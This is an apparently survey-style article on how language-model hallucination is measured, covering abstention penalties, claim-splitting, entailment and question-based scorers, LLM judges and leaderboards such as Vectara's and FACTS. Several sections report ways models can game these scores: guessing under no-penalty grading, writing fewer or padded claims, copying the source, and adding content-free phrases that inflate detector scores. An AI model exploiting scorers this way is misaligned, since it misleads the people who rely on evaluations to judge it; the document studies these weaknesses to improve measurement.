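The net score addresses a problem that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess can't lose points and might gain one. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, while answering "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses whenever it lacks the answer will outscore one that has learned the same facts but abstains.

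Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will end up selecting the ones that guess. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

The main measure in FACTS Parametric is accuracy, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI's o4 mini scores 20.4% and GPT-5 mini scores 16.0%, but o4 mini gives about four times as many wrong answers because GPT-5 mini abstains on two thirds of the questions.

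The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. Suppose that a model has probability *q* of being right, and that a wrong answer costs λ points. Its expected score from answering is

*q* − λ(1 − *q*)

and its score from abstaining is 0. Answering pays if *q* > λ(1 − *q*), which rearranges to *q* > λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set

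λ = *t*/(1 − *t*)

Then 1 + λ = 1/(1 − *t*), so λ/(1 + λ) = *t*. The penalty is 1 point with *t* = 0.5, 3 points with *t* = 0.75, and 9 points with *t* = 0.9. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has *t* = 0, so answering is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence.

SimpleQA Verified takes a middle course by ranking models on F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. F1 also rewards some guessing. If *N* is the number of questions, F1 equals 2*c* / (*N* + *c* + *i*). Answering one more question adds 2*q* to the top on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score whenever *q* exceeds half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 60% therefore gains by answering any question it has more than a 30% chance of getting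 right, and the threshold is lower for a model with a lower F1.

The argument shows what would maximise a score, but not how much of real models' guessing is due to benchmark grading. Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to pretraining, where a model has no pattern from which to learn a fact that appears only once. Argon's low hallucination rate suggests that a developer can produce a cautious model even while most benchmarks reward guessing.

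The argument also doesn't apply equally to every task. Artificial Analysis writes in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while someone who reads a wrong date usually gets no sign that it is wrong.

### Objections to the net score

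A model that abstains from every question scores 0. When the benchmark launched, that would have put it fourth out of 36, ahead of 33 models that had answered at least some questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that no real model behaved that way. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. They suggest that a later version could cut the penalty to half a point, so that a model which answers everything and gets half of it right would score 25 instead of 0. A model that always abstains would still score 0 but would rank lower. By the rule above, however, answering would then raise the expected score at any confidence over one third, which would bring back some of the guessing that the penalty was meant to discourage.

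A model that never answers scores zero, which is reasonable because it neither informs nor misleads anyone. Never answering distorts the hallucination rate more, because it gives the model a perfect 0%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 8%, but judging by its name it has only about 1.7 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to know many of the answers. Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its general Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and the complement of the hallucination rate for 5%. A model that never answered would get 5 of those 15 points.

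A more serious objection is that the penalty is fixed. The score counts a wrong answer as heavily as a right one, which suits tasks where the two matter equally, but few tasks are like that. With a penalty of 3, Argon would score about 42 and Fable 5.1 about 2, so the near tie in the table depends on the penalty as much as on the models.

Models also answer without being given the penalty. The instruction specifies that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. A model that abstains at 60% confidence has followed the instruction sensibly, yet it gives up an expected 0.2 points (0.6 − 0.4). The benchmark thus partly measures how well a model's caution happens to match an unstated threshold. Kalai and colleagues would state the threshold, which would also let a tester vary it and check whether the model abstains more as *t* rises.

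Partially correct answers add nothing to the net score, like abstentions, even when they are useful. For example, an engineer making a rough estimate could use the partially correct answer "25" for the heating value of coal coke.

Finally, an overall score hides differences between subjects. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. The law results are a better guide than the overall score when choosing a model for legal questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that the 600 questions they originally published are too few to give reliable results by subject, so such comparisons need the full question set.

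### Splitting long answers into claims

For biographies, explanations and other long answers, the usual method is to grade each statement separately, as Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) did in *FActScore*. They asked models to write biographies and scored each one in three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims that each state one fact.
2. Software retrieves passages from Wikipedia that bear on each claim.
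3. A judge model decides whether the passages support the claim.

The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies the model agreed to write. When people checked the claims, ChatGPT scored 58%. Automatic scoring came within two percentage points of the human scores, at a small fraction of the cost.

Suppose a model writes, "The Golden Gate Bridge, a suspension bridge that links San Francisco with Marin County, opened in 1936." This sentence contains three claims. A scorer can check them against Wikipedia, or against the travel article from the earlier example, which gives the wrong year and doesn't mention the type of bridge.

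| Claim | Supported by Wikipedia? | Supported by the article? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is a suspension bridge. | Yes | No |
| It links San Francisco with Marin County. | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1936. | No | Yes |

The procedure measures factuality when the reference is Wikipedia and faithfulness when it is the article. The sentence scores 67% on both, but two of its three claims each pass only one of the checks, so equal scores don't show that the same claims passed.

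Splitting an answer into claims can produce some that can't be checked alone. "It opened in 1936" can't be checked without the sentence that names the bridge. In *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google added a step in which a language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. They also replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, which covers more subjects but brings in less reliable pages. Their automatic checker agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the checker correct in 76, so the human labels were a weak standard for judging the checker.

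FActScore also measures only precision, the share of claims that are supported. A model can raise its precision by writing less, or by padding the text with safe statements such as "she was a person". Wei, Yang and colleagues counter the first tactic by also measuring recall, which is the number of supported facts divided by *K*, the number a reader might want. Recall is capped at 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With *K* = 64, a reply with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 90% but a recall of 14%, so it scores 24%. A reply with 48 supported claims out of 60 has a lower precision, 80%, but a recall of 75%, so it scores 77%. Choosing *K* requires a judgement about how much the reader wants to know.

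Unlike a faithfulness check, a factuality check against Wikipedia or the web has to start with a search for the right passage. If the search misses the evidence, the checker may mark a true claim as unsupported.

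## How faithfulness is scored and how reliable the scorers are

A faithfulness scorer only has to decide whether the supplied source supports what the model wrote. Researchers first approximated this decision by counting shared words, later trained classifiers to make it, and now often use a judge model. Scores now match human judgements more closely, but scorers still make enough mistakes to distort published hallucination rates.

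### Counting shared words

ROUGE, long the standard automatic measure for summaries, compares a summary with a reference summary by a human writer. Lin, in *ROUGE*, defined its basic form in 2004 as a recall score:

ROUGE-*N* = runs of *N* words shared with the reference / runs of *N* words in the reference

Suppose the reference summary of the travel article is "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1936". A summary that changes only the year, to 1938, matches six of the seven words and five of the six word pairs, so it gets 86% on ROUGE-1 and 83% on ROUGE-2. "1936 was the year the bridge opened" is faithful but gets only 57% and 17%. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, although the second reverses who killed whom, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L,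 which is based on the longest sequence of words shared in the same order, gives them 0.75 and 0.5.

Lin designed ROUGE to measure how much of a reference summary's content a system's summary covers, and tested it against human judgements of coverage. ROUGE doesn't use the source document, and it is much worse at measuring faithfulness. In the BBC study by Maynez and colleagues, one system turned Zac Goldsmith's nomination for mayor into the election of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and still got a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7 out of 100. Across the study, the rank correlation between ROUGE and human faithfulness labels was only 0.16 to 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, did no better, at 0.19.

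### Testing entailment sentence by sentence

An entailment classifier reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. This is much closer to measuring whether a source supports a summary, and the classifier Maynez and colleagues tried correlated at 0.43 with the human labels. But developers train these classifiers mostly on pairs of single sentences, while a news article may have fifty sentences.

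Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example of what can go wrong. A classifier that read a whole document and a three-sentence summary gave a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. They then compared every document sentence with every summary sentence, which gave these probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
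|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best support | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column and averages them, so the summary gets (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the third sentence, it would get 0.985. Because a single stray value can determine a column's score, a second version learns to score each column from the whole distribution of its values. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets.

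How much the splitting helps depends on the classifier. With a classifier trained on one common entailment dataset, splitting raised the simpler version's accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a classifier trained on a second dataset as well, accuracy was 72.1% with or without splitting.

Averaging also hides isolated errors in long summaries. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the summary gets 0.89. A faithful summary sentence can also fail the test if it combines facts from two parts of the document, because no single document sentence entails it.

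### Asking both texts the same question

Question-based checks look for disagreements between the summary and the article. If the summary says the bridge opened in 1937 and the article says 1936, software generates the question "When did the bridge open?", answers it from each text, and finds that the answers don't match.

*FEQA* (2020) draws questions from the summary to test whether the source supports the summary's content. Questions can also be drawn from the source to test what the summary left out, and a later method, QuestEval, uses both kinds. In tests by Laban and colleagues, QuestEval had a balanced accuracy of 69.4% and processed about 23 documents a minute, compared with about 430 for SummaC.

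Question-based scoring is weak because errors accumulate over its steps, and a question can contain the error it should expose. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.04 between their question-based score and human labels. In one garbled summary, a coal mine had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The software generated the question of what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer from both texts was "coal", so the question did not expose the error.

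### Training a detector

Developers can also fine-tune a small model to score a source and an output directly. This takes many labelled examples, which developers often create artificially. For FactCC, an early detector, researchers altered sentences by rule, using paraphrases as consistent examples and negations as inconsistent ones. A negation rule might turn a sentence from the bridge article into "The bridge did not open in 1936". Models' real errors are rarely that obvious. Laban and colleagues found that FactCC scored 75.9% on its own developers' test set but below 60% on two other datasets.

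A detector can also learn to give higher scores to wording that tends to accompany supported text. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), Ramprasad and Wallace added phrases with no factual content to summaries. The detector AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the UK release date of the PlayStation 4. When they added a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document, the score rose to 0.76. They chose that example because it was striking, but similar phrases raised the scores of four methods, including SummaC, by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting a real error did.

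### Using a language model as the judge

A judge model gets instructions, the source and the output, and writes a verdict, usually with reasons. The GPT-4o-mini judge in Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment was barely affected by the added phrases, but it sometimes preferred true claims that the source didn't support. This matters for knowledge conflicts like the one in the bridge example. They gave the judge altered Wikipedia articles, each with one summary that repeated the altered claim and another that stated the truth. The judge should have preferred the summary that matched the article, but it rated the true, unsupported one higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases.

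*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors and judges on four sets of human labels. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, whose detector, HHEM, was among those tested. The table gives each scorer's balanced accuracy, in percent, when it read the whole summary at once.

| Scorer | AggreFact (older summarisers) | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
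|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

The FaithBench column understates the performance of HHEM and GPT-4o because both were among the five detectors used to pick its difficult articles. GPT-4o beat the open version of HHEM on all four datasets. Vectara had claimed in its *HHEM 2.1* announcement that HHEM was better at detection than GPT-4, an earlier model than GPT-4o. HHEM is far smaller, with 110 million parameters, so running it on thousands of summaries takes little compute.

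Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge. To score a new summary, it gives the judge other models' summaries of the same article, with the errors that human annotators marked in them. These examples show which details models tend to distort.

In an example from a poster on the work, Tamber and colleagues gave FaithJudge a Grok 3 summary of a report on a chemical plant explosion. The report called the plant's product "reportedly carcinogenic", but the summary dropped "reportedly". The summary also said an earlier explosion had caused no casualties, when the report said only that there were "no reports" of any. FaithJudge flagged both changes, which would barely change a ROUGE score.

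With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best method without examples. It correctly labelled 322 of the 396 summaries with clear, unwanted errors and 176 of the 203 consistent ones. These figures exclude summaries whose worst label was "benign" or "questionable". When Tamber and colleagues counted those as unfaithful too, accuracy fell to 77.6%.

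FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the annotators' ranking. It reversed six of the 45 pairs of models, while the ranking from Vectara's HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. But FaithJudge only works for articles that people have already annotated, and its own leaderboard uses 511 sources from FaithBench and RAGTruth. It may also miss errors that the annotators missed, and the recheck of RAGTruth suggests such oversights are common.

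### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has run its public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Besides its retrieval software, the company sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem that the leaderboard measures. Vectara evaluates each model in three steps:

1. The model gets a passage and a prompt that asks for a concise, factual summary using only that passage. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, limits the summary to 20% of the passage's length, and supplies a fixed sentence for declining when the text is unusable.
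2. HHEM compares the summary with the passage and gives a score from 0 to 1. Any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. The hallucination rate is the number of summaries below 0.5 divided by the number of passages that the model summarised.

A summary scoring 0.49 therefore counts the same as one scoring 0.02, and the rate doesn't show how many errors a summary contains or how serious they are.

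The hallucination rate excludes passages that the model declined to summarise, so Vectara also reports an answer rate, the share of passages that the model summarised. Suppose a model summarises 100 passages and hallucinates in eight, including five of the ten hardest. Its hallucination rate is 8%. If it declined those ten, its hallucination rate would fall to 3 out of 90, or 3.3%, but its answer rate would drop to 90%. Vectara's charts of the best models include only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

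The original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles from sources such as CNN, the BBC and Wikipedia. Tamber and colleagues report that the median length was about 217 words and that a quarter of the articles had 42 words or fewer. Passages that short give a model little to condense and few chances to make mistakes. As models improved, their scores bunched together at the top.

Vectara replaced the set with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. It classes 3,939 of them as highly complex. It gives a news feature about panic attacks as a simple example, and a passage from a chip's technical manual on how input pins determine the boot order as a complex one. Hallucination rates rose for most models and are higher on long and complex articles, so rates from the two versions are not comparable.

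The detector may also make more mistakes on harder text. Vectara's announcement of the new set gives no figures for how often HHEM agrees with human readers on it. The accuracies in the table above are only a rough guide, because they are for an open version of HHEM and the new leaderboard uses the commercial version.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) uses longer and more varied tasks. Its 1,719 human-written tasks include question answering, summarisation and rewriting, and each comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Judges first check whether a response addresses the request, then whether the document supports the response. The score is the share of responses that pass both checks, averaged over the judges.

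Version 2 keeps the requests but changes the judges' prompt and replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. Cheng and colleagues chose the new pair by testing candidates on 320 human-labelled responses. The precision and recall they published imply the following counts.

| Judge and prompt version | Supported responses passed, of 252 | Unsupported responses caught, of 68 |
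|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, version 1 | 249 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, version 1 | 223 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, version 1 | 198 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, version 2 | 210 | 33 |
| GPT-5, version 2 | 183 | 46 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest plain accuracy of the five, 81%, because it passes nearly every response and most responses are good. It catches only 10 of the 68 bad ones. The new judges catch many more, but they also reject more responses that the human raters accepted. GPT-5 rejects 115 responses, and the raters agreed with only 46 of those rejections. Some of the other 69 may contain errors that the raters overlooked, as annotators did in other datasets. But if the raters were right, a model that always kept to its document would pass the support test only about 78% of the time, averaged over the two judges.

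### What a scorer's mistakes do to a ranking

The effect on a leaderboard follows from two numbers. Let *s* be the share of unfaithful outputs that a scorer catches and *t* the share of faithful outputs that it passes. If a model's true hallucination rate is *h*, its measured rate is

*sh* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *h*)

The measured gap between two models is then their true gap multiplied by (*s* + *t* − 1). Balanced accuracy is (*s* + *t*)/2, so a scorer with a balanced accuracy of 75% halves every gap. For the two FACTS judges, the multiplier averages about 0.36, which would shrink a true gap of ten points to about 3.6. FaithJudge, with a balanced accuracy of 84%, would shrink it to about 6.8. The models keep their order on average, but small gaps become harder to distinguish from sampling error.

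This calculation assumes that the scorer makes mistakes equally often on every model's text, which is doubtful because scorers perform very differently on different kinds of text. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined six types of scoring method on four datasets of dialogue and question answering, with outputs from 37 models. Critic, a detector trained on dialogue, scored 0.74 to 0.83 against human labels on three sets of dialogues, but 0.49 and 0.53 on two sets from another benchmark, which is about as good as guessing. The methods also agreed only weakly with each other. Two of them seemed to do well on some data because they labelled every response a hallucination and most of the responses were hallucinations.

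GPT-4 as a judge had the highest average agreement with people, 0.74, followed by a combination of five methods at 0.72. The ranking is approximate because Kulkarni and colleagues measured agreement differently for methods that give yes-or-no verdicts and methods that give graded scores. They did not test summarisation.

Two newer open-weight judges still agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with one another. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the judges' scores with expert ratings of how consistent 320 summaries were with their sources. Krippendorff's alpha with the experts was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 3.5.

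Judges do better when the reference is compact and complete, such as a biography that its subject can verify, than when it is a 20,000-word contract. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and tested whether judges could find the errors he had identified. The best judge reached an F1 score of 0.93.

Summary length also distorts the scores. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. If a judge has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each supported sentence, independently of the others, and a single flag fails the summary, then a faithful summary of five sentences fails 41% of the time and one of ten sentences fails 65% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster in difficult passages, which would make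 the effect smaller.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also score its own output, or that of related models, too generously. This bias is hard to measure because a judge that ranks its own answers higher may simply have written better ones, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces through earlier studies. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for this in a study of medical answers by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements.

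Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so judges seem to favour text like their own whether or not they know which model wrote it. Judges can also favour related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of one Qwen-based model with another.

These studies are about general quality, where style matters more than it should in a check against a source. Tamber and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which three models judged one another's faithfulness on the 511 FaithJudge sources. The table shows how many responses each judge marked as hallucinated.

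| Model evaluated | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself first, and all three ranked Llama 4 Maverick last. The choice of judge affects the rates much more than the rankings. The same responses by o3-mini-high have a hallucination rate of 6%, 13% or 18%, depending on the judge, so a rate means little unless the judge is named.

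Liu and colleagues also found limits to self-preference when they compared human and model summaries. They used all five of their models as judges, and every one rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness.

Google's researchers use more than one judge model in FACTS Grounding to reduce bias. Averaging two judges' scores halves the effect of one judge's bias towards its own developer's models but doesn't remove it. Since version 2, the judges have included models from Google and OpenAI, but no longer one from Anthropic.

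### Short, evasive and copied answers

A model can also get a high faithfulness score by making fewer claims. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, a one-claim summary is fully faithful 98% of the time, a ten-claim summary 82% and a twenty-claim summary 67%. Vectara's prompt sets a maximum length but no minimum. The leaderboard reports average summary length, so readers can spot models that write very short summaries, but they can't tell whether summaries of normal length include the main points. To check that, an evaluator needs to measure coverage, for example by testing whether the summary answers questions drawn from the source.

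Evasive answers can be any length. FACTS Grounding checks whether a response addresses the request, which catches evasive answers such as the vague reply about Q3 revenue. FaithJudge similarly counts a response as a hallucination if it fails to summarise the article in any meaningful way.

Copying is harder to catch, because a copied sentence can be relevant and fully supported. Maynez and colleagues note that a document always entails its own first sentence. They recommend combining entailment scores with a measure such as ROUGE, which can show that a copied sentence misses what a human summary would include. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations in their tests by copying the article. Vectara's length limit prevents a model from copying the whole passage, but the model could still copy a few sentences.

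In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues measured how much copying from the source improves faithfulness. They split training examples into quarters by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source, and trained a separate copy of the BART summariser on each quarter. People then judged the faithfulness of the models' summaries of 200 articles. These are the results for news headlines, in percent.

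| Training examples | Coverage of the output | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 |

The training did not target faithfulness, yet faithfulness rose by 17 points as copying increased. Coverage counts words, so Ladhak and colleagues also recommend density, which reflects the length of the copied passages and so distinguishes a summary that reuses the source's vocabulary from one that copies whole sentences.

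The paper uses the four models as a control to measure "effective faithfulness", a system's faithfulness compared with that of a control with the same coverage. For example, a training method called loss truncation raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but also raised coverage from 76.1% to 79.6%. Interpolation between the last two rows of the table gives a control score of about 87.8% at that coverage, so the method did no better than copying alone would. Another system chose the least copied summary that a detector still accepted. Its faithfulness was lower, at 84.2%, but its coverage was only 64.6%, where the control would score about 81.7%, so it was more faithful than its level of copying would predict.

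## Comparisons of many models on both scores

A model's rank on factuality is only a rough guide to its rank on faithfulness. A 2024 comparison scored small open models on both properties, and a 2025 comparison did the same for leading commercial models. The two rankings agreed moderately in 2024 and weakly in 2025, but the comparisons covered so few models that this difference could be due to chance. Scoring rules cause some of the disagreement between the rankings, because benchmarks treat abstentions differently and average unlike tests. But some models perform so differently on the two properties that scoring rules alone probably do not explain the gap.

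### The Hallucinations Leaderboard

Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, tested 20 open models on 15 tasks. The models had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters and are weak by today's standards. Each one received a factuality score and a faithfulness score, which are plain averages of its results on these tasks:

| Score | Type of task | Datasets | Measure |
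|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Closed-book questions | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA | Exact match |
| Factuality | Telling true statements from false ones | TruthfulQA, FEVER, True-False | Accuracy |
| Faithfulness | Summarising news | XSum, CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-L |
| Faithfulness | Answering from a passage | SQuAD 2.0, NQ-Swap | Exact match |
| Faithfulness | Answering exam questions on a passage | RACE | Accuracy |
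| Faithfulness | Following instructions | IFEval, MemoTrap | Accuracy |
| Faithfulness | Spotting unsupported text | FaithDial, HaluEval | Accuracy |

Exact match gives credit only when the model's answer has the same wording as the reference. NQ-Swap tests knowledge conflicts. Each question comes with a supporting passage in which the answer has been replaced with a random one of the same type, such as another name, place or date. A model passes if it gives the replacement, even though it is false.

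### Whether instruction tuning trades one property for the other

Seven of the models were tuned versions of four base models, so Hong and colleagues could compare scores before and after tuning. The last column below, recalculated from their results for each task, gives the change in average score on the five tasks that test a model against a supplied text and are not scored with ROUGE-L (SQuAD 2.0, NQ-Swap, RACE, FaithDial and HaluEval).

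| Base model | Tuned model | Faithfulness | Factuality | Change on the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 37.9 → 38.7 | 40.1 → 42.5 | −0.4 |
| Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b | 37.9 → 37.1 | 40.1 → 51.4 | −0.6 |
| Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-13b-Chat | 39.8 → 42.3 | 44.5 → 44.6 | +0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.6 → 43.3 | 55.4 → 50.7 | −5.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7b | 38.6 → 36.1 | 55.4 → 55.1 | −9.8 |
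| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes-2.5 | 38.6 → 43.9 | 55.4 → 57.4 | −4.0 |
| Falcon-7b | Falcon-7b-Instruct | 32.8 → 33.6 | 41.7 → 38.9 | −8.2 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models more faithful while their factuality rises slightly or falls, which they say suggests a trade-off. The table gives this conclusion limited support. Faithfulness rose in five of the seven tuned models and factuality in four. The two Llama chat models and OpenHermes improved on both, and Zephyr got worse on both. Only Mistral-Instruct and Falcon-Instruct gained faithfulness while losing factuality, and Falcon-Instruct's gain was less than one point. Vicuna gained factuality but lost faithfulness.

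The paper's explanation is also weaker than the term "trade-off" implies. It says that following instructions more closely "might not always lead to improvements" in accuracy, which would be equally true if the two were unrelated.

Vicuna's 11-point gain in factuality comes mostly from one dataset. It scored 56% on TriviaQA, while its base model, Llama-2-7b, scored 9%, and that difference alone adds 7.8 points to the average of six results. On the other two closed-book datasets, Vicuna did slightly worse than Llama-2-7b. Llama-2-7b could probably answer far more than 9% of the TriviaQA questions, because it beat Falcon-7b on both of those other datasets, and Falcon-7b scored 59% on TriviaQA. Exact-match scoring probably rejected correct answers from Llama-2-7b because of their phrasing. If so, Vicuna's gain on TriviaQA came mainly from the format of its answers rather than from new facts.

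The faithfulness gains have a similar weakness. Mistral-Instruct's score rose by 4.6 points overall, but the two summarisation tasks and two instruction tasks added about 7.8 points, while the other five tasks took away about 3.1. On NQ-Swap its score fell from 69% to 55%, so it followed an altered passage less often than its base model did. All four models tuned from Mistral and Falcon lost between 4 and 10 points on those five tasks, while the changes in the three tuned from Llama are small enough to be rounding error.

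These results don't show that tuning improved faithfulness, if faithfulness means keeping to a supplied text. They may even show some harm, although exact-match scoring exaggerates losses in chat models. A tuned model that answers "The bridge opened in 1936" instead of "1936" can be faithful and still score zero. Exact-match scoring would also explain why OpenHermes fell from 34% to 7% on SQuAD 2.0 but rose slightly on NQ-Swap and RACE.

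### Larger models

Hong and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within a family. The table shows how many points each score gained between the smallest and the largest model.

| Family | Parameters | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million to 2.7 billion | +2.2 | +4.9 |
| Bloom | 560 million to 7.1 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion to 13 billion | +1.8 | +4.4 |
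| Llama-2-Chat | 7 billion to 13 billion | +3.6 | +2.1 |

Larger models scored higher on both measures in every family, and in three of the four families factuality rose more than faithfulness. Hong and colleagues suggest that a larger model stores more knowledge in its parameters and so depends less on the text it is given. Results from MemoTrap support this. In this test, models must complete or translate text in ways that conflict with something they have memorised, and accuracy fell from 76% for the smallest GPT-Neo to 52% for the largest.

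On NQ-Swap, larger models gave the substituted answer in the passage more often, as GPT-Neo's score rose from 14% to 42% with size and Bloom's from 25% to 51%. They should have given it less often if they relied less on the supplied text. The smallest models may have failed because they couldn't find an answer in a passage at all. Larger models seem to read better but also to repeat memorised phrases more, and an average over both kinds of task hides this.

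### Problems with the averages

Averaging treats a point on one task as equal to a point on another, although their scores have very different ranges. On XSum, the best of the 20 models scored 22 and the worst scored 2. On FaithDial, even the smallest GPT-Neo model scored 79%, well above Llama-2-7b's 70%, so a high score there probably requires little ability. Scores on FEVER and True-False, unlike those on closed-book questions, start near 50% because a model that guesses between two labels is right about half the time.

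ROUGE-L is a particularly poor choice for two of the nine faithfulness results. In the earlier BBC study, ROUGE scores barely correlated with human judgements of faithfulness. XSum makes the problem worse, because about three quarters of the journalists' sentences in that study's sample contained details missing from the article. A system that reproduced such a sentence would get a perfect ROUGE-L score for text that the article didn't support.

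SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct is an example of how much these choices can change a score. In the paper's task results, it averages about 55 for factuality, close to the top, and about 30 for faithfulness, the lowest of all 20 models. It scored 0 on CNN/Daily Mail and 1% on SQuAD 2.0, yet it did as well as similar models when choosing among given answers about a passage. The very low scores on tasks where it had to write its own text are therefore probably due to output in an unexpected format.

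For the 17 models whose two averages appear in the paper's tables, the rank correlation between faithfulness and factuality is about 0.70. Adding the other three models from the task results lowers it to about 0.50, mainly because of SOLAR. Among the 12 of the 17 models with at least seven billion parameters, it is about 0.43. Much of the agreement therefore comes from very small models scoring badly on both measures. Someone choosing among models of similar size would learn less about one property from the other.

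A model's family predicted its results better than whether it had been tuned. When Hong and colleagues grouped the models by their results on all 15 tasks, models with the same pretraining mostly ended up together, whether or not developers had tuned them. The researchers attribute this to shared architecture and training data.

### The FACTS results of December 2025

The FACTS suite gives a more recent comparison. Google DeepMind (2025) announced its results for 15 models in December of that year. FACTS Grounding tests long answers based on a supplied document, and FACTS Parametric tests closed-book questions. The table shows the grounding scores, parametric scores and abstention figures from Cheng and colleagues, all as percentages. The last column is 100 minus the percentages of correct answers and abstentions.

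| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Abstained | Correct, of those attempted | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 1.9 | 64.5 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 5.1 | 32.3 | 64 |
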